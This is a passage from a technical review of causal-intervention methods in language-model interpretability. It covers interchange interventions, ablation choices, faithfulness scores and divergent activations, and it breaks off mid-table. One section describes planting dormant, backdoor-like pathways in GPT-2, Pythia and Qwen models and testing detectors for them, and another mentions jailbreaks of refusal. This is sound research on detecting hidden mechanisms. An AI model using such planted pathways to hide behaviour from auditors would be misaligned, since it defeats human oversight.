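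| What the experimenter swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

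Swapping one direction in the MLP nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that no later computation uses also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because the test sentences used names, objects and templates that were absent from training.

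Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions are facts about the network's geometry rather than illusions, and that the test for them can reject genuine variables. In the copying network, they remove the disconnected part of the direction for h₃, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the unit that carries the number.

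However, this drop comes from the length of the vector. The test Makelov and colleagues describe swaps the whole component along the remaining direction. This requires rescaling the vector to length 1, and the output is then 5. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the drop larger, but the calculation gives the opposite.) The rescaled test also passes the dormant-pathway direction, because this network's output depends on only one combination of hidden units. The copying network therefore shows how a dormant pathway works but can't show whether the test detects one. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions.

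On GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues interpret an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring success by the reduction in the logit difference, since lowering the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. This objection is weaker here because the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, and a reduction of 46.7% would lower it to about 1.9. Their results also suggest that low interchange accuracy doesn't rule out a real contribution. Directions trained separately on each head of layer 8 all scored 0%, including those for two heads that the IOI circuit relies on for this information, while a direction trained on the whole residual stream scored about 70%.

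The two groups agree that the MLP contributes little to this information in normal operation, but they disagree about whether to call a successful swap there an "illusion". Either way, a researcher who wants an explanation needs evidence for a learned direction besides its effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues provide some for the direction in the residual stream. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-mover heads is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the heads known to supply the positional information write to it. Such evidence requires prior knowledge of the circuit, which researchers rarely have for a new behaviour.

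Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. DAS could make it answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that training on a single pair of facts produces a direction that only returns the source's answer, which is a fair criticism of that experiment. The result may still help explain why, as other researchers had found in work on model editing, a small change to an MLP's weights can alter a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it too could work through a dormant pathway.

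### Flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm

DAS normally restricts R to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction the definition no longer distinguishes between algorithms. Given any algorithm for a task and any network, some invertible map aligns them perfectly on every interchange intervention if five assumptions hold:

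1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the map itself can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Every input produces a distinct activation, so the map can identify the input from its activation. Every output can be produced by some activation, so the map can then send each swap to an activation that gives the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but note that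 language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity on Pythia, a family of open language models. Their algorithm for the IOI task had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. A flexible non-linear map could align this algorithm even with models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights, so the high accuracy must have come from structure in the map rather than in the model.

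With rotations, by contrast, interchange accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model approached 100% only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own performance. Restricting the map therefore makes a high score informative, because success is no longer guaranteed. But the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the model encodes the variable linearly. A low score could mean that the variable is absent or that the model encodes it in some other way. For example, Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that models represent the days of the week in a circle, which a search for one direction would miss.

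Even a rotation may learn part of the answer, since Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Testing on new material helps to expose this. When the test sentences used names absent from training, the flexible map's accuracy dropped sharply. The maps did generalise to other unseen sentences, so a random split into training and test data would not have revealed the problem. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity and recommend deciding case by case.

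### Many explanations of one small network

Stricter limits on the map might leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for a nearly complete search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two algorithms give the same answers but use different intermediate variables, so it makes sense to ask which one the network implements.

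Méloux and colleagues used two methods to search for explanations of how a network computes XOR. In the first, they removed parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned logical operations to the neurons in each circuit and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables with 100% interchange accuracy. They found 159 distinct matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of the resulting explanations contradict each other about what the network computes or where it does so.

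As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. Choosing the simplest explanation did not leave a unique answer either.

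These networks are far smaller than language models, and their hidden layers have much more capacity than XOR needs. Realistic tasks might constrain a network more tightly. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. These results don't show that large language models have the same problem, but anyone who claims a unique explanation for such a model has to give a reason why the problem would not arise there.

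An explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network give the same predictions for every intervention an engineer might perform, the engineer can use either. The choice matters when their predictions differ outside the original tests, such as for a new kind of prompt or a simultaneous change to two variables.

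### Three levels of causal evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often answer one causal question and report the answer to another. They use Pearl's distinction between three levels of evidence, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** do certain activations predict refusal? If h is the activation and y the response, the test is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result shows that someone can read off refusal from this layer. It does not show that the layer causes refusal.
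- **Intervention:** does setting h to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? A positive result shows that this change affects refusal on the tested prompts. It does not show that the experimenter has found the model's own refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt that succeeded as a jailbreak, which change to h would have made the model refuse? A positive result applies to that run of the model. Extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the variables interact.

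Evidence at one level cannot establish a claim at a higher level without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. For example, patching studies often say that a component "encodes" a concept or that a circuit is "the" circuit. The count depends on how one reads such wording, which may only be a convention of the field.

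Counterfactual claims have been described as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". For activations, this seems too pessimistic, because an experimenter can set the activations to a chosen vector, rerun the same jailbreak and compare the probabilities of refusal. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, the experimenter must first establish which vector corresponds to recognising harm, and rerunning the model cannot establish that.

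### What causal representation learning can prove

Causal representation learning studies the assumptions under which a learner can recover hidden variables from data. It supposes that some variables c, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produce the observations x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(c). The aim is to recover c up to an equivalence class, which is a set of answers that the evidence cannot tell apart. A common target is recovery up to permutation and scaling,

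learned variables = PDc,

where D multiplies each variable by a number and P changes their order. Sentiment might then appear as the seventh learned variable with its sign reversed, but no learned variable would mix sentiment with topic.

Accurate reconstruction alone cannot achieve this. Suppose an encoder r and a decoder q reconstruct the data perfectly, so that q(r(x)) = x. For any invertible function m, the encoder m⁻¹∘r and the decoder q∘m, where ∘ means applying the right-hand function first, do equally well:

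(q∘m)(m⁻¹(r(x))) = q(r(x)) = x.

If r has one coordinate for speech and another for music, m can mix them without affecting the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder rules out many such mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can still have similar losses. Persuasive feature labels do not prove that the autoencoder has found the right features.

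A proof of recovery therefore needs additional information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, a 2025 method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the changes between pairs are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to permutation and scaling.

A simplified case illustrates the role of diversity. Suppose changing the sentiment of a text adds a vector u to the activation, and changing its topic adds a vector w. If some pairs of texts differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences between activations lie along u or along w, and a learner can separate the two. If every pair changes both by the same amount, all the differences lie along u + w, and a learner can't recover u and w separately, however much of this data it has. A researcher who labels the combined direction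 "sentiment" will also change the topic whenever they intervene on it.

This assumption is hard to guarantee in language models. Concepts often occur together in ordinary text, as politeness and formality do, and a researcher may not know which other properties change along with the intended one. Writing pairs by hand gives more control, but only over the concepts the writer has thought of. The theory also assumes a true set of variables behind the data, and nobody has a list of those variables for a language model. Joshi and colleagues respond by defining concepts relative to the available interactions. Their analogy is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

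Recovering a concept, like successfully probing for one, does not show that the model uses it, so the researcher still has to intervene on the recovered variable. The guarantee makes it clearer what they are intervening on.

Some tasks need more precise recovery than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the subspace that a group of related concepts shares, while editing a piece of knowledge requires separating its individual elements. An engineer who wants friendlier answers could accept a subspace that mixes politeness with warmth, but it would not support the claim that the model has a variable for politeness.

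## What value should the mediator be set to?

After choosing a variable to intervene on, the experimenter must choose a value to replace it with. Researchers use at least six replacements: zero, the variable's mean over a set of prompts, its original value plus Gaussian noise, its value on a randomly chosen prompt, its value on a matched counterfactual prompt, and the constant that changes the output least.

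These can give very different answers. Suppose a mediator M is 0 on half of all prompts and 10 on the other half, and the outcome is Y = (M − 5)². Then Y is 25 on every prompt, so switching M between its two values doesn't change Y.

| Replacement for M | Outcome afterwards | Type of effect | Average Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y(a, M(a)) | None | 25 |
| Zero | Y(a, 0) | Controlled | 25 |
| Mean, which is 5 | Y(a, 5) | Controlled | 0 |
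| Least disturbing constant, 0 or 10 | Y(a, m*) | Controlled | 25 |
| Value on a matched prompt | Y(a, M(a')) | Natural | 25 |
| Value on a random prompt, G | Y(a, G) | Interventional | 25 |
| Original value plus noise ε, with standard deviation 3 | Y(a, M(a) + ε) | Depends on the noise | 34 |

Mean ablation sets M to a value it never takes, which lowers Y from 25 to 0 and makes M look essential. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 raises Y by the variance of the noise, which is 9. With a standard deviation of 10, the reported effect would be 100.

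Zero ablation gives the right answer here only because 0 is one of M's two values. Suppose the model stored M + 5 instead, and the next layer subtracted 10 rather than 5. Every output would be the same as before, but zero ablation would now give (0 − 10)² = 100. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zero ablation in its main experiments, acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) discusses one exception, which is dropout. This technique sets random components to zero during training, which trains a model to treat zero as missing information. But retraining a model with dropout produces a different model from the one under study.

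### Constants and controlled effects

Setting M to a constant gives a controlled effect, because M no longer depends on the prompt. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, defines the related quantities in statistics. The controlled direct effect is the average of Y(a, m) − Y(a', m). Subtracting it from the total effect gives the portion eliminated, which is the part of the total effect that would disappear if everyone's mediator were m. In a network, this is the difference between two ablation experiments, one on each prompt:

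[Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, m)] − [Y(a', M(a')) − Y(a', m)].

An engineer who plans to fix M permanently needs to know the portion eliminated, but it doesn't measure mediation. In an example based on one from Miles, the treatment A is 0 or 1, M is 0 or 1 with equal chance whatever the treatment, and Y = A × M. The total effect is ½. If M is fixed at 0, the treatment has no effect, so the portion eliminated is ½. If M is fixed at 1, the treatment has an effect of 1, so the portion eliminated is −½. None of the effect passes through M in either case, because the treatment doesn't change M. A nonzero portion eliminated can therefore come from either mediation or interaction, and its value doesn't show which.

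### Random draws and interventional effects

Statisticians call an intervention stochastic when it replaces a variable with a random draw from a distribution that the researcher specifies. They apply this to mediators because natural effects are often impossible to identify in people, as in the insomnia example. Let G(a) be a random draw from the mediator values that patients with the same background would have under treatment a. The interventional indirect effect is

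E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))].

This method doesn't require giving anyone the mediator value they would have had under the other treatment, so it doesn't need the cross-world assumption. *Distributional Causal Mediation via Conditional Generative Modeling* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from average outcomes to whole distributions of outcomes, since a treatment can leave the average unchanged while widening the gap between the best and worst results.

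Miles objects that such an effect can be non-zero when no individual has a mediated effect. To adapt the argument to prompts, suppose half of them are short and half are long. For short prompts, a head outputs 1 on the clean version and 0 on the counterfactual version, but later layers don't use the head's output and Y is always 0. For long prompts, the head outputs 0 on both versions, but Y equals whatever value the head has. No prompt has a mediated effect, because the head's output changes only on short prompts, where it doesn't affect Y.

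If we draw the head's value at random from all clean runs, it is 1 half the time. This raises the average Y on long prompts to ½ and the average over all prompts to ¼. If we draw it from the counterfactual runs, it is always 0, so Y is 0. The interventional indirect effect is therefore ¼, although every natural indirect effect is 0. Miles proves that effects close to ¼ or −¼ are possible in a similar case with binary variables.

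VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued that this could happen only in "extremely unusual settings", where the treatment changes the mediator in one group of people and the mediator changes the outcome in an entirely different group. Miles replies that ruling out these settings requires a further assumption, and that even with one such assumption the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. The objection also matters for reporting results. Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen (2023), in *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference*, reviewed applied studies that used random draws and found extensive evidence of "identity slippage", in which researchers estimate one causal quantity but interpret it as another.

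Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, proposes a different remedy, which changes the information passed along one connection without changing the variable. Díaz compares this to studies of hiring discrimination in which researchers send employers résumés that are identical except for the name. This changes the information the employer receives without changing anyone's race. Díaz proves that the resulting measures are zero when no mechanism operates along the path in question.

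The original reason for random draws doesn't apply to a network, because the experimenter can compute the natural effect directly. Resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on a random prompt, therefore needs another justification, and it is also subject to Miles's problem. In the example above, resampling from clean runs raises Y from 0 to ¼, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the head transmits the difference between the prompts. Drawing only from prompts of the same length would prevent this mistake. The more closely the researcher matches the prompts, the closer the random draw comes to the matched counterfactual value.

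### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives a different reason for resampling. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that the model can do the task without the information the component carries about the current input. They rarely mean that the component's output has no effect on the model. They could test that claim by replacing the activation with huge numbers, which would break almost any model. Resampling removes the information about the current input but keeps the component's usual range of values, whereas setting the activation to zero or the mean also removes the variation.

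Causal scrubbing extends this test from one component to a complete explanation of a behaviour:

1. Write the explanation as a small graph of calculations, and match each calculation to a part of the model.
2. Choose a random reference input and work backwards from the output.
3. For each part that the explanation includes, use an activation from a random input on which the matching calculation gives the same result.
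4. For each part that the explanation leaves out, use an activation from any random input.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average performance with that of the original model.

Suppose the explanation is that one component checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so the experimenter can swap that component's activations between them. If performance falls, the component must have carried something else the model needed. If performance holds up, the explanation has passed a demanding test, although Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every incorrect explanation.

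Few explanations of language models are good enough to pass this test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to understand, but even these circuits don't pass. The paper uses mean ablation instead and acknowledges that it is a weaker test. In early experiments, activation patching made it much easier to get good scores, but the resulting circuits were less complete.

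### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson object that a random draw not only removes information but also supplies information about the wrong input. They call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, each correct on half the prompts, and relies entirely on M to choose. It normally gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. Without the information in M, it could do no better than 50%, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its normal output distribution and this one would be about 0.64. If M is instead set by a random draw, it has the wrong value half the time, and the model then gives the wrong answer a probability of 99%. The divergence is about 4.5 in those cases, so the average is about 2.25. Losing the information in M accounts for only about 0.64 of this average, and the rest comes from giving the model the wrong value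 of M.

Optimal ablation tries to isolate deletion by choosing the constant that does the least damage. If p(x) is the model's output distribution on prompt x, and p(x, m) is its distribution when M is set to m, the optimal constant is

m* = the value of m that minimises E[KL(p(x) ‖ p(x, m))],

where the average runs over the prompts for the task. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The mean itself is optimal if the rest of the model is linear in M and the loss is the squared error. It fails in the example at the start of this section because the output depends on M through a square.

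Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. The result covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not added noise or a matched counterfactual value, which can retain information about the original prompt.

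Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They ranked the components by this loss and compared each ranking with the one from matched counterfactual prompts.

| Ablation method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
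| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

If the search finds the true optimum, the theorem guarantees that the first three percentages can't exceed 100%. They therefore show how large the difference is, but not that optimal ablation measures importance better. The comparison with matched prompts is more informative because no theorem guarantees its result. For circuits with 1,000 connections, optimally ablating everything outside the circuit gave a loss 32% lower than using matched values, even though those can retain useful information. The loss was also 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with resampling.

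Li and Janson also applied the method to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. An earlier technique, causal tracing, adds noise to the vectors for a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" and then restores clean activations in different parts of the model. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing the subject with an optimised constant reduced it to 8.7%, which suggests that the noise had not removed all the information about the subject. The constant also separated the important layers from the others more clearly. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers there recovered more than 20.2% with the noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with the noise.

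Optimal ablation doesn't fully remove spoofing, since every possible value of a component might carry some misleading information. It may also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. But an optimiser that adjusts constants throughout a model has many opportunities to find one, and Makelov and colleagues did find a dormant pathway in GPT-2 small. A low loss therefore shows that the rest of the model can do the task with well-chosen constants, but not that it normally does so.

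### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

Patching a matched value gives a natural effect, but the experimenter has to write the matching prompt. For the IOI task, the prompt can swap the two names' roles or use three unrelated names, and Heimersheim and Nanda showed that this choice affects what patching finds. The choice also affects the size of the effect.

If a head carries the information that John occurs twice in the clean prompt, its patched value after a role swap is evidence that Mary occurs twice, which favours the wrong answer. With three unrelated names, its value indicates no repetition. In Li and Janson's terms, the role swap adds spoofing, while the unrelated names come closer to pure deletion. A larger effect after a role swap therefore doesn't mean that the head is more important. But unrelated names also change which names the model has to carry forward, so the measured effect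 combines that change with the removal of the repetition. To study only the repetition, an experimenter can keep the first two names and change only the third, as in the earlier example with "Alice".

All of these prompts keep the original sentence structure, so patching largely misses components that detect that the next word should be a name. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include those components, and mean ablation for those who take the need for a name as given.

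For some tasks, a matching prompt is easy to write. For "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", the experimenter can change the first year to one that ends in 01, which makes almost any later year a valid completion. Li and Janson point out that more general behaviours may have no suitable counterfactual, partly because the two texts usually have to match at almost every token.

The choice of value can affect the size of the circuit found more than the mechanism it reveals. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looked for the circuits that protein language models use to recognise repeated sequences, and compared several ways of altering the repeats. The alterations produced circuits of different sizes, but the smallest circuits lay largely inside the others and still performed well when tested with other alterations.

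### How much do the scores move?

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains. For the IOI circuit, faithfulness is the ablated model's logit difference between the right and wrong names, divided by the full model's. Wang and colleagues reported 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the ablated model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and a score above 100% means that its logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the full model's.

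Several choices moved the score:

- Resampling gave lower scores than the mean, although the difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters ablated whole components rather than the connections between them.
- Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating components. The version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%.
- Ablating every token position, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
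- Averaging over more prompts to compute the mean activation raised it.

The score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the ablated model has 3 and 2. Dividing the ablated model's average by the full model's average gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on the real data too. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the two models match poorly on many prompts.

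Miller and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect which circuit a researcher finds. They used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct answer was known. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. It uses a connection that carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. An earlier study had searched for circuits using resampling but judged the results against the zero-ablation answer, which made its search methods look worse than they were. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

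Later work confirms that the choice of value can reverse a conclusion. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same automated search had found for the same task, and tested whether the more faithful circuit also performed better on new prompts. On one benchmark, the more faithful circuit performed worse in 8.4% of comparisons when faithfulness was measured with resampling, but in 51.9% when it was measured with zero ablation.

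Some findings hold under every method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add 1 to the correct answer of every sum. Ablating the heads responsible reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and restored ordinary addition to 100%, whether the experimenters used zero, the mean or a value matched to each sum. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares interventions as part of its method, keeping the set of heads fixed and reporting their effects under removal and under patching in both directions. It does not assume that a single circuit exists independently of the intervention.

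## Do intervened states still belong to the model's normal operation?

Mean ablation can set a mediator to a value it never takes. Copying a value from a real prompt avoids this but may still put the model in a state that no prompt produces, which violates positivity. Researchers usually test the looser condition that the new state resembles the natural distribution, meaning the distribution of activations the model produces on ordinary inputs. They call a state outside this distribution divergent.

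### Combining natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping values between natural states can produce states that diverge from the natural ones. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc, gives (1, 1), which is outside it at a distance of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 from the centre. Some swaps stay inside, such as (0.5, 0) with (0, 0.5), but a researcher who tries enough pairs will eventually produce a state outside the disc.

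The general theorem states exactly when this can't happen. Let M be the set of natural activations, and let Iᵢ be the set of values that coordinate i takes in M. Swaps never leave M if and only if

M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d,

which means that every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. If M has this form, a swap clearly stays inside it. For the converse, take any combination of possible values. Start with a natural vector that has the right first coordinate, swap in the second coordinate from a vector that has the right one, and continue to the end. If no swap ever leaves M, the final vector is also in M, so M contains every combination. A convex set (one without dents or holes) passes this test only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

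The same proof works when each "coordinate" is a block of numbers, such as the output of an attention head. So patching a head always keeps the model within its normal states only if each of the head's outputs can occur with every state of the rest of the model. This is unlikely, because all the heads process the same prompt. Rotating the axes, as DAS does, would solve the problem if the normal states formed a tilted box, but not if they formed a disc, which has the same shape at every angle.

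Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in real models. They tested two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They tested a third, Boundless DAS, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one cloud would have to move to match another. All three methods produced activations that were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other in a baseline comparison. The distance covers every dimension, including any that later layers ignore, so it doesn't show that the methods gave wrong answers.

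### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Suppose an intervention adds a vector v to an activation h, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues apply the same idea to all later layers together. They consider v harmless for claims about the final output if adding it to every natural activation leaves that output unchanged. It could still mislead a researcher who studies the layers in between.

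A new combination of values can also be harmless. Suppose a variable b is about 5 when another variable is high and about 2 when it is low, but later layers use only the sign of b. Copying b = 2 into a run where the other variable is high creates a state that never occurs naturally, but the output does not change.

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that natural inputs leave dormant. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has four inputs and three units:

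u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive, and B otherwise. The difference between the average A activation and the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds it to each B activation.

| State | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
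|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions change the answer to A. The first works through u₃, which is zero on every natural input, while the second works through u₁, which the network also uses for a natural A. Someone who saw only the answers would count both as evidence of how the network recognises A.

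The first intervention can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. An extended version of the network has a third answer, C, with the score u₃ + c − 1, where c depends on the context. A scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ and wins ties, while B always scores 0.25. On the natural inputs, C can win only if c is above 1.25. After the first intervention, it wins whenever c is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts with c = 0.5 would see the expected answer A, but at c = 1 the same intervention produces C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that nobody can test every context.

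### Testing detectors with planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across modified and unmodified versions of these models. In one task, the models with planted pathways chose "are" or "is" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that".

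Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts, and the model answers them as before. An intervention that pushes x past the threshold turns the unit on. Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway:

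- **Silent:** new units write directly to the model's output scores.
- **Hijack:** the planted units add input to one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they spread that input over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they spread it over 128 neurons and clip each one to its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

Each intervention was run both with the planted pathways on and with them off. An intervention that produced the intended answer only when the pathways were on counted as a wrong-mechanism success.

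Measuring how far an intervened activation is from natural ones detects these cases poorly. Liu and Chen scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat approximation of the natural activations nearby both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task.

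Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. They also tried a check from Grant and colleagues, which adds the unusual part of an intervened activation to other natural activations and measures how much the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

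### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen propose looking at what happens after the intervention instead:

1. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron on natural prompts, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention, and record the answer and the logit difference.
3. Repeat the run, but clamp every later neuron to its natural range for that answer, one layer after another.
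4. Divide the loss in the logit difference by its typical size on natural prompts.

The score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1 if the intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and the typical value is 3. Divergence that doesn't affect the later layers has a score of 0, because clamping doesn't change the result.

This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed pathways in every model. These are easy cases, since clamping a silent unit to zero is almost the same as turning the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the correct label. The in-range pathways are harder because every neuron stays within its usual limits. A second version of the test first projects each layer's activity onto a surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural examples, which can reveal unusual combinations. These are the scores for in-range pathways:

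| Model | Task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Pronoun | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Verb | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
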